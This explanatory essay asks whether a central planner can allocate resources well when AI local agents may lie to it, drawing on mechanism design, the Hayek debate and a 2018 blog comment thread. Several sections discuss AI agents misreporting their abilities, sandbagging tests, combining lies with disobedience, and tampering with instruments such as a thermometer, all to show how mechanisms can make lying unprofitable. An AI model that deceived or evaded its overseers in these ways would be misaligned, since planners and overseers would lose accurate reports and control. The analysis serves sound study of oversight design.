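# Whether a central planner can be robust to dishonest AI agents

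## The planner, its local agents and the dispute

In central planning, one decision-maker decides who gets which resources and what they should produce with them, to serve a single overall goal. In a market, many separate buyers and sellers make these decisions. The Soviet Union tried to plan a whole economy, and large firms plan on a smaller scale when head office divides a budget among departments. The planner can be a person, a committee or an AI system.

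A central planner depends on others for most of its facts. For example, it has only a factory manager's word for how many spare parts are in the storeroom. AI systems may soon hold many local posts like the manager's. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that, in the coming decade, agents may work across the economy, planning and carrying out long, complex tasks with little human oversight. A local agent is an AI system that runs one part of an economy or organisation, reports to the planner and carries out its share of the plan. Its training or instructions may direct it to pursue the success of its own part, which can differ from the success of the whole. The dispute is over whether a planner can still do its job when such agents may lie to it.

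### The allocation problem

A planner needs a measurable goal, a stock of limited resources, and some knowledge of how inputs turn into outputs. For example, a planner might have two units of computing capacity to divide among three local agents, A, B and C, each running a research team. The value of a unit is how much the team's results would add to the planner's goal.

| Agent | Value of a first unit | Value of a second unit |
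|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 |

The planner divides at most two units among the agents to maximize total value. There are six ways to hand out both units. Giving both to A yields 16, both to B yields 11, and both to C yields 9. Giving one each to A and B yields 18, to A and C yields 15, and to B and C yields 13. The best plan therefore gives one unit each to A and B.

The same exercise becomes enormous for a national economy. The statistician Cosma Shalizi lists the requirements in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet mathematicians who hoped to run their country by optimisation. The planner must begin with a quantity to maximise, which requires a relative weight for every good, since at some point more towels mean fewer diapers. It needs complete and accurate knowledge of the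 available resources and of all the ways the economy can convert inputs into outputs. It must also sort goods so finely that everything within one category is interchangeable. The method of Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet pioneer of this kind of planning, also requires every relation to be linear, so the ten-thousandth towel must take as many resources to make as the first. Finally, the planner needs an immense amount of computing time.

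Shalizi accepted that a planner's figures need not be perfectly accurate. If the errors are random and lean neither way, some optimisation methods do well on average, though with some risk of going badly wrong. Lies are a more serious problem, because a liar picks the direction of the error. Shalizi wrote that people will lie to planners about resources and capacities, and that there is "no good mathematical way" of dealing with this. The essay then moves on to computing time.

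### Three difficulties

Arguments about planning often conflate the difficulties of computing a plan, gathering what people know and getting them to report it honestly. A planner could overcome any one of these and still fail on another.

Computing a plan is hard even when every reported figure is true. Shalizi's 2012 estimate uses the best guarantee then available for solving linear problems, in which the number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as the number of variables raised to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long. The economist Alec Nove had put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983 at 12 million, and Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a plan must also distinguish a coat in Smolensk from a coat in Moscow, and listing each product separately at a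 thousand locations turns the one second into about a thousand years. The estimate rests on an upper bound for arbitrary linear problems, so an economy with a convenient structure might be easier to plan. Shalizi saw no good reason to expect such a structure, but accepted that planning is possible within limited domains and that these will widen as computers improve.

The older debate about socialism was mainly about knowledge. Mises (1920) argued that where the community owns all the mines, machines and raw materials, nobody trades them, so they have no money prices. Without prices, a planner cannot work out whether to use a watercourse for electricity or extend a coal mine. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find workable prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge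 in Society*, granted that for someone with all the relevant information the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but objected that nobody ever has all that information. Much of what matters is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty, and it is lost when a central board lumps unlike things together in its statistics.

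AI has reopened that debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that machines can now record and transmit much of the knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and process far more of it at once. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive what stock was to spare and which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but with detailed sales data, Walmart's headquarters can now know better than the shopkeeper. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that powerful AI favours centralised control, though they expect some decisions to stay local. The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek. In a July 2026 statement, it describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and says that a centralised intelligence faces the same obstacle as earlier planners (quoted from the *Wall Street Journal* on an economics blog by DBx, 2026).

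Even an agent that can pass on what it knows to the centre may do better by reporting something else. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's 2007 Nobel lecture, credits Hayek with the idea of comparing economic institutions as systems of communication. It dates the decisive next step to 1972, when Leonid Hurwicz asked what incentives people have to communicate their information. That question led to mechanism design, the study of rules that turn people's reports into decisions. The field had existed for forty years when Shalizi wrote, so the remark about mathematics is too sweeping if it means that no mathematics of lying exists. Whether the available methods are good enough for a planner is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the planner must give up to use them.

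In this field, an agent's type is everything relevant about itself that it knows and the planner does not, such as its values, costs, stocks and abilities. Its report is what it tells the planner about its type. A misreport is a report that differs from what the agent believes and is made to serve the agent's own aims. An agent that overstates its needs in good faith has made a mistake, which better measurement may correct. Misreports can also be understatements, as when a factory hides half of its stock so that the planner will send more.

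In the example, C's type consists of the values 5 and 4. If C reports them truthfully, it gets nothing. Suppose that C cares only about its own team's results and claims that its first unit is worth 20. A planner that believes this gives one unit to C and one to A, and expects a total of 30. The plan is really worth 15, which is 3 less than the best total, because C has gained a unit worth 5 to it and B has lost one worth 8. Any claim above 8 for C's first unit would have taken the unit from B. If C had also claimed 12 for its second unit, it would have received both units, and the plan would have been worth 9, half of the best total.

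A faster computer would not have helped, because 30 is the highest total that the reported figures allow. C could have sent the truth as a single number, so the problem was also not that its knowledge was too tacit or too fleeting to send.

### The 2018 exchange

Two opposed answers to the problem of dishonest agents appeared on the same day in the comments under a blog post. The commenters used first names or pseudonyms and replied to one another within hours. They stated each position concisely but offered no proofs or data.

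*Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018), a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, concedes for the sake of argument that the computing power of 2018 might have been enough to run a small economy from around 1800. But Tabarrok argues that an AI will never be intelligent enough to organise a modern economy perfectly. Firms and individuals use AIs too, so a planning AI would have to take the decisions of all those other AIs into account, and Tabarrok does not expect any one AI to be far enough ahead of the rest to do so. More computing power makes the planner stronger but also makes the economy more complex. Tabarrok credits the idea to Don Lavoie, author of *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985).

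Tabarrok's 2018 argument is about complexity alone, not incentives to lie, although Tabarrok knew the literature on those incentives well. In a 2007 article on the Independent Institute's website, Tabarrok described Hurwicz as trying to find out when Lange's goals could be met despite Hayek's objections, and saw "little hope" that mechanism design would rescue those goals. Tabarrok repeated the complexity argument in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), and predicted that millions of AI agents will take part in markets and that no single AI will rule them all.

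Some readers objected to the word "perfectly", which sets a standard that no planner and no market could meet. A commenter called Alistair disputed the reasoning itself. Alistair wrote that, to the planner, a subordinate firm that relies on an advanced AI is no different from one that relies on an inscrutable person, and the AI may even be easier to deal with, since it might state its preferences coherently. Alistair argued that Tabarrok wrongly assumed that nobody can reliably model a complicated thing in less detail. Economists do this all the time, and people can guess what a friend would like for lunch without being as clever as the friend. So a planner could work with coarse models of millions of AIs, each as powerful as itself, provided that the agents have properties that tend to make their choices converge, at least most of the time.

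Doug, another commenter, thought this was a good point but said it holds only if all the AIs have perfectly aligned interests. An AI can predict the broad behaviour of another, which Doug named Bob, as long as Bob cannot deceive or conceal. Even a remote possibility that Bob is dishonest "blows up the size of the model space", because every friendly act then fits many different hidden motives. Bob also wants to keep its motive hidden, so it models how the observer might detect it; the observer must then model how Bob might evade detection, and so on. Doug concluded that working out Bob's motives from its behaviour is likely to be computationally intractable. Doug acknowledged that nobody can say much about how superintelligent systems will behave, and that one AI might find it easy to audit another's code, but took the results of cryptography as a sign that concealment is easier than detection.

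Alistair replied that afternoon, accepting that local AIs may be selfish and strategic, and that the planner may be unable to model their strategies in enough detail. Alistair argued that this does not matter because the planner only has to work out what the agents should do for the good of society, which is much easier than predicting what they would choose for themselves (though "still laughably difficult"). Once the planner has the answer, the local AIs "just have to shut up and do what they are told". Alistair noted that agents might game the system by controlling the flow of information to the planner, but considered this separate from the original question.

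A commenter called Sure argued that an agent could inflate its allocation slightly by reporting values that the planner's coarse model would round in the agent's favour. Alistair agreed that agents might do better for themselves by supplying false information. Sure also described a factory that can make its product from copper or silver and sees a small advantage in copper, too small to show up in the planner's model. If every such factory asks for copper, the planner runs short, rations it, and then faces a rush for silver. Alistair replied that under a plan the factories do not choose. The planner sends silver and states how many products it expects back. If it has misjudged what silver yields, the plan will be less efficient but still feasible, and the same would be true if a person ran the factory. Alistair said elsewhere in the thread that this was devil's advocacy and that central planning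 had no appeal.

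## Obeying instructions and reporting truthfully

Alistair's reply to Doug in the Marginal Revolution thread has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The planner looks for the socially best plan, not each agent's selfish one.
2. The best plan is easier to find than a prediction of selfish behaviour.
3. The agents carry out the instructions they receive.
4. So it does not matter if the agents are dishonest.

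This compliance argument works if the planner already knows the agents' stocks, values and production possibilities. Suppose the planner in the running example can see the true table of values. It gives one unit each to A and B, and ignores whatever C says. The plan is worth 18 however selfish and cunning C is. The planner does not need the premise about difficulty, because it has no reason to predict C's behaviour.

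Alistair assumed a planner of this kind. When another commenter suggested that buyers might understate what they were willing to pay, Alistair asked whether the planner didn't already have enough information about preferences. Elsewhere in the thread, Alistair said the planner's information problem was very large and perhaps insurmountable, but separate from the problem of computing a plan with perfect information.

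The argument fails when the instructions depend on the agents' reports. If the agents' true types are t and they report s, the planner computes the plan x(s) from those reports. Obedience ensures that the agents carry out x(s), but the planner wants x(t). In the running example, C claims 20 and then uses the unit it receives exactly as instructed, but the plan is still worth 3 less than the best one.

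A planner could protect itself by ignoring reports, but it would then lose whatever the agents could have told it. If it knew nothing about the three teams, picked two at random and gave one unit to each, the plan would be worth 18, 15 or 13, averaging about 15.3. That is slightly better than the 15 it gets by believing C, but well below 18.

### The copper and silver case

Sure's factories, which can use either copper or silver, raise the same difficulty. Each order leaves a little copper over, which a factory can store in case copper becomes scarce. Sure valued this advantage at half a unit, but the model measures value only to the nearest whole unit. The planner therefore cannot see the advantage, and expects about half of the factories to want each metal.

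Alistair answered that the planner, not the factory, chooses the metal. But if the planner underestimates how much a factory can make from silver, the factory can fill its order and keep the surplus. Alistair thought this objection was weak because a planner could make its production functions (its estimates of how much a factory can make from given inputs) as fine-grained as it liked.

A finer production function requires better information, though, and the factory may be the only source. Suppose a factory can make 100 products from a shipment of silver but reports that it can make 90. The planner orders 90, and the factory delivers them and keeps the leftover silver. Alistair had conceded only as a side issue that agents might control the flow of information, but it is the main problem for a planner that learns its production functions from the factories.

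Sure replied that the agents would at least roughly understand which measures the planner used and could manipulate them to get more resources. Sure also argued that passing local knowledge to the centre either loses some of it or shifts the real decisions to the agents. Alistair called this a really good objection.

### Honesty and obedience

An agent can mislead the planner, disobey it, or both. For example, a depot might hold 100 spare parts and need 40. The planner orders every such depot to ship any parts it reports having beyond 40.

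| | Obedient | Disobedient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Reports 100 parts, receives an order for 60, ships 60 | Reports 100 parts, receives an order for 60, ships 20 |
| Dishonest | Reports 50 parts, receives an order for 10, ships 10 | Reports 50 parts, receives an order for 10, ships none |

In this example, the planner gets fewer parts from the obedient liar than from the depot that reports honestly and then disobeys. It is also less likely to notice the lie than the disobedience, because if it counts the parts that arrive, it will find that the honest depot sent 40 fewer than ordered, while the liar sent exactly what was ordered.

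Economists call the difficulty of getting honest reports adverse selection. Moral hazard is the difficulty of getting people to follow instructions when their actions are hard to monitor. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, combined the two problems. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) describes the agents in that model as having information and making decisions that the planner cannot observe. Myerson's Nobel lecture explains the idea with a trustworthy mediator, who hears each agent's report in confidence and then recommends an action to each. A plan is incentive compatible if each agent does best by being honest and obedient when it expects the others to be so too. By the revelation principle, this test covers far more than institutions with a mediator.

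In these terms, the premise of the compliance argument is that there is no moral hazard, but its conclusion is about adverse selection. Whether current AI agents follow instructions is an empirical question, but even perfect obedience would not make their reports true.

The theoretical paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the pairing of obedience and truthful reporting to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. An agent reports its type to a mechanism, the announced rule that turns reports into instructions and rewards. The agent then receives an instruction and may learn more before it acts. The mechanism must deter double deviations, in which an agent misreports its type and then disobeys the resulting instruction. For example, an agent might pretend to be less capable than it is and then take a dangerous action.

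Deterring lying and disobedience separately is not enough. Suppose a planner gives capable agents demanding work under close supervision, and weak agents light work with little supervision. A capable agent's gains might be as follows.

| | Obeys | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it is capable | 5 | 3 |
| Reports that it is weak | 4 | 7 |

An honest and obedient agent gets 5. If it only lies, it gets 4, and if it only disobeys, it gets 3. But if it does both, it gets 7, because the lie leaves it with unmonitored spare capacity. A planner that checked for lying and disobedience only separately would wrongly conclude that its mechanism was safe.

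Leaving out uncertainty, the condition that rules out all three kinds of misconduct is

u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>t</sub>) + w(t, a<sub>t</sub>) ≥ u<sub>t</sub>(a) + w(s, a)

for every type s that an agent of type t can claim to be, and every action a that it can take. Here u<sub>t</sub>(a) is the value of action a to the agent, a<sub>t</sub> is the action that the mechanism recommends after an honest report, and w(s, a) is the reward for reporting s and then doing a. The agent's abilities limit the claims it can make. A capable agent can fail a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but a weak agent cannot pass a test that is beyond it.

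The same framework makes the compliance argument precise. Bergemann and colleagues let the planner prohibit an action by attaching an infinite penalty to it. If the planner prohibits everything except the recommended action, the agent cannot disobey and can choose only what to report. The condition still has to hold for that choice. In the running example, with no rewards, C gets 0 if it reports honestly and 5 if it claims 20, so the condition fails.

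If the planner can observe the agent's type, and the agent learns nothing new before acting, then suitable rewards can support any plan that the agent is physically able to carry out. Alistair had this situation in mind. But if the agent learns something new, the planner may again be unable to tell whether it has obeyed. For example, if the instruction is to use copper unless the batch is impure, only someone who has examined the batch knows what the agent should have done.

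Alistair wondered what, if anything, the local AIs would decide under a true central plan. The planner could make every decision itself, but then it would make no use of what they discover on the spot. If it lets them act on their discoveries, they may be able to disobey without the planner noticing.

### Planning with honest agents

Even if every agent is honest and obedient, the planner has to work out what to ask them and how to use their answers. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this case in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members share an aim but have different information. Each member follows a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes and any messages it receives. They look for the rules that give the best average result. A message is worth sending if it improves that result by more than it costs.

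Suppose agents X and Y share a machine that only one of them can use each day, and neither gets anything if both try. For each agent, the machine is worth 10 on good days and 4 on bad days. Half of each agent's days are good, independently of the other's, and each agent sees only its own value. Without messages, the best they can do is let the same agent use the machine every day, for an average of 7 a day. If X can tell Y each morning whether it is having a good day, X can use the machine on its good days and leave it to Y on the others. The average rises to 8.5, which is the most they could achieve even if each knew both values. But if X cared only about its own results, it would announce a good day every morning, and the average would fall back to 7.

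A planner with many agents needs a more systematic way to exchange messages. Dantzig and Wolfe (1960) showed how to split a large linear planning problem into parts. A coordinator announces prices, and the manager of each part proposes the best plan for that part at those prices. The coordinator then finds the best mix of old and new proposals that fits overall supply and demand. This produces new prices, and the managers respond with new proposals. The process ends after a finite number of rounds.

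A simple version works in the running example. The planner announces a price for a unit of computing capacity, and each agent asks for every unit that is worth more to it than the price. At a price of 4.5, A asks for two units and B and C for one each, which is twice the supply. At 9, only A asks for a unit. At 7, A and B each ask for one and C for none. This matches the supply, and the planner has found the best plan without seeing the table of values.

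The agents in this procedure only compare the price with their values and never pay it, so a dishonest C can request one unit at any price. The planner then receives three requests at a price of 7 and raises the price to 9. B drops out, A and C get one unit each, and the plan is again worth 15.

The messages can also go the other way. In *Two-Level Planning* (Kornai and Liptak, 1965), the centre proposes an allocation of resources, and each sector replies with shadow prices, which measure how much more it could achieve with a little more of each resource. Suppose the planner in the running example starts by giving both units to A. A reports that its second unit adds 6, while B and C report that a first unit would add 8 and 5. The planner moves one unit from A to B, which raises the total from 16 to 18, and no further move would help. Kornai and Liptak treated the exchange as a game between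 the centre and the sectors, and proved that, under certain conditions, the value of the game equals the best result a fully informed centre could achieve.

In *Iterative Multilevel Planning with Production Targets* (Weitzman, 1970), the centre sends production targets instead. It starts with a generous estimate of what each firm can produce, computes the best plan from these estimates and gives each firm its target. If every firm can meet its target, the plan is optimal. A firm that cannot meet its target replies with an efficient alternative that it can achieve, and with the rates at which it could trade one good off against another near that point. The centre rules out the failed target and any others that these rates show to be impossible, then computes a new plan.

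This procedure suits managers who could not describe everything their firm can do. Weitzman argued that even the people closest to a firm's operations know only a small part of its efficient possibilities in advance, but can work out the relevant part if asked in a practical way. So by asking specific questions, the planner may still learn some of what an agent could not write down in full.

Weitzman openly left "veracity, and implementation" (roughly, honesty and obedience) out of the model. This matters because the centre only ever narrows its estimate of what a firm can do. If a firm falsely says it cannot meet a target, the centre may permanently rule out something the firm can do.

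These methods may work poorly even if the agents are honest. Kornai (1969), in *Man-Machine Planning*, reported that methods for splitting up large linear problems had all been slow to approach the best plan. Computing power was also severely limited. According to Kornai (1967), in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, the most powerful computer then working in Hungary could easily solve linear problems only if they had 100 constraints or fewer. Even so, calculations for the cotton and synthetic-fibre industries showed possible savings of up to 12 to 15 per cent compared with the official plans. These savings were only on paper, but they suggest that a planner can improve on existing plans without finding a perfect one.

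More computing power would not solve every problem with prices. In the running example, a single price works because no agent gains more from its second unit than from its first. This is a simple case of convexity, which many planning methods assume. Suppose instead that C's project needs two units to run at all, and is then worth 19. The best plan now gives both units to C, but no price makes honest agents ask for exactly two units in total. Below 9.5, C asks for two units and A for at least one. Between 9.5 and 10, only A asks for a unit, and above 10 nobody does. The economist Tjalling Koopmans admitted in 1957, in a passage that Vietorisz quotes, that economists assumed convexity mainly because of the state of their knowledge, not because it was realistic. In such cases, the planner must ask agents for more than their demand at a single price, which gives dishonest agents more to lie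 about.

### Recording what agents know

An agent has less scope to lie about something the planner can find out another way. If head office receives sales figures directly from the till, a shopkeeper gains nothing by misreporting them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI can turn local knowledge into data is therefore relevant here, even though their model is about who should own assets and does not include lying.

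They describe three ways in which AI makes knowledge easier to transfer. It makes existing records, such as old archives, easier to use. It extracts know-how that people have never written down, for example by learning from recordings of experts at work. And it finds patterns that no person could have listed, such as signs of fraud in a large set of transactions.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who put more effort into improving a business when they own its assets. If a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, the manager should own the assets that depend on it. If the knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra investment, and α is the share of that value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is a fifth, for example, coordination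 must raise the value by more than 60 per cent. Central ownership may still be better below this threshold. In a version with many managers, the threshold doubles if headquarters can process information about only half of the local businesses, so AI that processes more information also favours central ownership.

One of their examples comes close to putting the compliance argument into practice. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer traffic. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. The chain is a favourable case for the argument because its shops do much the same things every day and headquarters can forecast much of what it needs to know.

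Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise several limits. AI systems can fail in rare situations for which they have little data. Some decisions cannot wait for a distant controller, as when a rover on Mars must act before a message from Earth could reach it. And nobody can write instructions for every possible event, so local agents may need the authority to deal with surprises. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI and communications improve.

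A planner also cannot rely on records alone, because they show what has happened, and an allocation often depends on what an agent would do with resources it has not yet received. In the running example, no record could show directly that C's first unit would be worth 5, because C had not used it yet. The team's past results might make a claim of 20 look suspicious, but they would not disprove it if C said its new project was much better than the old ones.

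A more basic objection to the idea that AI could give a planner all the knowledge it needs is that much knowledge is tacit, and some of it emerges only when people act and trade. This objection appears in a 2026 post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem that summarises a paper by Brennan McDavid, Lynne Kiesling and David Chassin. A household might tell an AI agent how to balance comfort against its electricity bill, and realise only after seeing the results that it wanted something else. Better records of the household's earlier instructions would not have revealed this, because the household did not know it either.

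The post also cites simulations by Imas and Krishnan in which congestion cut welfare by 88 per cent when everyone used AI agents. Introducing a price mechanism recovered most of the loss. Knowledge Problem treats this as support for Hayek. The simulations are good evidence that AI agents need something to coordinate them, but weaker evidence against planning, since a planner can announce prices too.

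The objection about knowledge that does not exist yet is harder to answer with better data. Until that knowledge exists, an agent cannot lie about it and the planner cannot use it. But once the agent has acted, it may be the first to know the result, and the planner again has to rely on its report.

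## Whether the planner must model a dishonest agent

An obedient agent can still lie, so a planner might try to work out which agents are lying and by how much. According to the modelling objection, it will fail:

1. To plan, the planner must predict what each agent will do.
2. If an agent may be deceptive, the planner must consider many more explanations of its behaviour.
3. The agent anticipates the planner's efforts to detect deception, the planner must anticipate this in turn, and so on without end.
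4. The planner is not much more powerful than the agents.
5. So the planner cannot predict the agents, and cannot plan.

In the 2018 Marginal Revolution discussion, Tabarrok supplied the premises about prediction and relative power, and Doug supplied the ones about deception.

Tabarrok credited Don Lavoie, whose case against planning was about knowledge. In *National Economic Planning*, Lavoie (1985) argued that advanced technology depends on knowledge scattered among thousands of people, and that comprehensive planning is "logically incapable" of bringing it together. The economist Wassily Leontief thought overcoming our ignorance of the economy's detailed workings was ambitious and difficult, but Lavoie called it "a hopeless dream" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2016). Lavoie also described the complexity of the modern world as a reason to rely on market forces (reprinted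 in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2019). None of these passages is about lying, and all of them would apply even if every agent were honest.

Recent versions of the argument place more emphasis on how clever the agents would be. Tabarrok wrote in 2025 that the future economy will look like "an economy of von Neumanns", referring to the mathematician who helped found game theory. In *AI and Political Economy*, the philosophers Robson and Tosi argue that a planning AI would have to model how other AIs behave, including how each one models every other. With 1,000 agents, there would be about a million of these models of one another, and a further layer would raise the number to about a billion. They consider the task impossible unless nearly all citizens let their AIs synchronise with one another.

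*The Political Economy of Complexity* (Moreno-Casas, Espinosa and Wang, 2022) gives a more theoretical reason to doubt that any planner could be powerful enough. It cites Hayek's argument that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects. An economy contains its own planner and plan, so the paper concludes that the planner can never fully know the economy. For example, if an agent can work out what the planner expects it to request, and then requests something else, every forecast will be wrong, however fast the planner's computer is.

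### What a coarse model misses

These arguments rule out complete prediction, but a planner may not need it. Moreno-Casas and colleagues, who reject planning, report that Hayek thought people could predict general patterns in systems too complex to predict in detail, and that he compared this to gardening, where the gardener controls only some of the conditions. They also acknowledge that conclusions about planning can depend on what one means by control. Alistair's coarse models of millions of AIs would also predict patterns, which is enough for some purposes. For example, a planner can forecast a city's demand for electricity without knowing why any one agent switches on a machine.

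Agents that know the planner's model can exploit whatever it leaves out. Suppose a planner rounds each claim to the nearest whole number, and 1,000 agents have values spread evenly between whole numbers. If the agents are honest, rounding raises about as many values as it lowers. But an agent with a value of 7.4 can claim 7.5, and the planner then records 8 instead of 7. If every agent exaggerates by up to 0.1 when this helps, the planner will record about 100 values one unit higher, making the total about 100 too high, though no single claim looks suspicious.

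These small lies do little harm when the planner only has to rank the agents. If it treats a true 7.4 and a true 8.4 as equal, it can lose at most 1 by choosing wrongly, and it could lose almost as much if the agents rounded honestly. Small lies do more harm if the planner uses the total to decide how much capacity to build. Rounding also doesn't limit the size of a lie. In the running example, C claimed 20 for a unit worth 5.

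Sure offered the board game Puerto Rico as evidence that coarse models of other players lose to fine ones. Each player has only seven basic choices, and rough models are easy to build, yet Sure knew of no program with a coarse model that could beat one with a fine model. This is a fair warning to anyone who has to outguess opponents, but a planner, unlike a Puerto Rico player, can write the rules.

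### Making lies pointless

Suppose every depot wants ten more spare parts than it needs, because a reserve makes its work easier but any parts beyond that get in its way. If the planner grants all requests, a depot that needs 40 parts requests 50. If the planner notices the padding and starts deducting ten from each request, the depot requests 60 and still receives 50. If the planner deducts 20, the depot requests 70. Each move is a step in Doug's regress, and the planner gains nothing from any of them.

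The planner could instead ask each depot how many parts it needs and announce that it will send ten more than the answer. The depot now truthfully reports 40 and receives 50, as before. If it reported 50, it would receive 60, which is more than it wants.

The revelation principle extends this to any mechanism, however elaborate. Suppose each agent has found its best way of responding, given how it expects the others to respond. An agent of type t sends the message m(t), which may be a lie. The planner can build an honest version of the mechanism as follows:

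1. It asks each agent only for its type.
2. When an agent reports type s, the planner works out m(s), the message an agent of that type would have sent under the old mechanism.
3. It feeds these messages into the old mechanism and carries out the result.

If every agent is honest, the old mechanism receives the same messages as before and produces the same result. If an agent of type t reports s instead, the old mechanism receives m(s) in place of m(t). But the agent could already have sent m(s) under the old mechanism, and it chose m(t) because no other message gave it a better result, so it gains nothing by misreporting.

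If m(t) was the agent's best message whatever the others sent, honesty is now best whatever the others report. Economists call a mechanism with this property truthful, or strategy-proof. If m(t) was best only because of what the agent expected the others to send, honesty is best only when the agent expects them to be honest too.

If the planner starts from a mechanism in which agents lie, it has to know m, and so has to predict the lies. But it can instead start from a rule that assigns a plan to each combination of types, and check whether any type would gain by claiming to be another. For this it needs to know what each type would gain, but not how an agent would scheme to get it. Bergemann and colleagues make a similar point about auctioneers, who can raise revenue without understanding how the human brain makes choices.

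Greater cunning then doesn't help the agent, because no lie would be profitable. Doug cited cryptography to show how hard detection is, but cryptography also shows that a defender can sometimes do without detection. A good cipher protects a message from eavesdroppers even if the sender knows nothing about their motives.

An honest mechanism can still produce a bad plan. Suppose the planner in the running example believes any claim of up to 20 per unit and draws lots between plans that look equally good. All three agents claim 20 for both units, so the six possible plans look equal. Their true values average about 13.7. In the honest version, the planner asks for the true values, replaces each with 20 and draws lots. No agent has a reason to lie, but the plan is just as poor on average. The revelation principle lets a planner consider only honest mechanisms, but the best of them may still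 fall well short of the 18 it could achieve if it knew the types.

The planner must also follow the rule it announced. Once it learns that a depot needs 40 parts, it will be tempted to send only 40, and a depot that expects this will pad its report again. The proof assumes that the planner can commit to this rule before it hears the reports.

A less obvious assumption is about which lies an agent can tell. Suppose a performance test detects large drops in effort but misses small ones, so a strong agent can pass as average and an average agent as weak, but a strong agent cannot pass as weak. The planner wants to give extra computer memory only to weak and average agents. It can do this by giving memory to every agent that reports being weak, because average agents will lie to get it and strong agents cannot. No honest mechanism can match this, because it would have to give memory to agents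 that report being average, and strong agents would then claim to be average.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that if one type of agent can pass as a second, and the second as a third, then the first can also pass as the third. They consider this reasonable because it holds for certificates that an agent can withhold but cannot forge. It does not hold for a test that catches only large drops in effort, so a planner that relies on such a test may lose something by insisting on honest reports.

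### What the planner must still know

A planner that does not have to predict lies must still know which types are possible and how each type values the outcomes. Depending on the mechanism, it may also have to know what the agents believe about one another.

Suppose three sites keep their goods in a shared cold store. The ideal temperatures for their goods are 2, 4 and 9 degrees, and each site is worse off the further the store is from its ideal. If the planner sets the temperature to the average of the three reports, honest reports produce 5 degrees. The site that wants 4 degrees can get it by reporting 1. But if the others had reported 2 and 3, it would need to report 7. Its best lie depends on what the others report, so the planner cannot predict it without knowing what the site expects them to report.

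The planner could instead use the middle report, which is 4 degrees. The site that wants 2 can change this only by reporting more than 4, and the site that wants 9 only by reporting less than 4, and either change would move the result further from what that site wants. The same reasoning works for any three reports, so honesty is best whatever the others report. The planner does not need to know the sites' ideals, their beliefs or how clever they are.

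Rules like this exist only where the planner can rule out some preferences. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more alternatives is strategy-proof in general unless one agent dictates the result. Choosing the middle report avoids this limit because each site's satisfaction falls steadily on both sides of its ideal.

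Doug's worry about the number of possible explanations is therefore reasonable, but less serious than it first seems. An agent whose type consists of 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible types, and about 1.1 trillion combinations of a true type and a false claim. Checking them one by one would be slow, and each further feature roughly quadruples the number. But individual checks are unnecessary for the cold store, because a single argument covers every possible ideal temperature.

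That argument still depends on the agents' motives. Suppose the site whose goods need 4 degrees also wants to spoil the goods that need 9, and so prefers 3 overall. It reports 3, and the planner sets the store to 3. The rule has revealed the site's preference, but the planner asked what the site's goods need. To get a true answer, the planner must know that each site cares only about its own goods.

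An agent may also do something that the planner never considered. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the planner has a complete list of the actions that any agent might take, but does not know which of them a particular agent can take. If tampering with the thermometer is missing from the list, no condition on reports will prevent it. A more capable agent is more likely to find such an action, so the relative strength of planner and agents does matter here. A planner can guard against some of these actions with checks and limits that do not depend on the agent's aims.

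### Beliefs about beliefs

The averaging rule would work if everyone knew that each site expected the other two reports to average exactly its own ideal. The site that wants 4 degrees would then report 4. But a planner has no good reason to assume this, and if that site expects the others to report 2 and 9, it will report less than 4 to bring the average closer to its ideal.

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for assuming that too much is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He accepted that the rules of a trading procedure may be common knowledge, but objected to assuming the same of one trader's estimates of another's preferences. He thought game theory would become useful in practice only by weakening such assumptions step by step. His criticism is especially relevant to AI agents, because a planner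 may have seen too little of a new agent's behaviour to judge what it believes about the others.

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on AI agents, addressed the criticism in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005). They separated what an agent wants and can do from what it believes about others, and asked which rules a planner can carry out whatever the agents believe. One sufficient condition is that honesty would remain each agent's best choice even if it learned everyone else's type, as long as the others report honestly. This is enough because if honesty is best in every case, it is best however likely the agent thinks each case is.

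Bergemann and Morris also showed that, in a wide class of settings, a rule that works for all beliefs must meet this condition. Those beliefs include certainty about the other agents' types. If a lie would benefit an agent against some particular combination of types, the agent will tell it when certain of facing that combination. The equivalence can fail in some settings, such as when the agents' payments must add up to zero.

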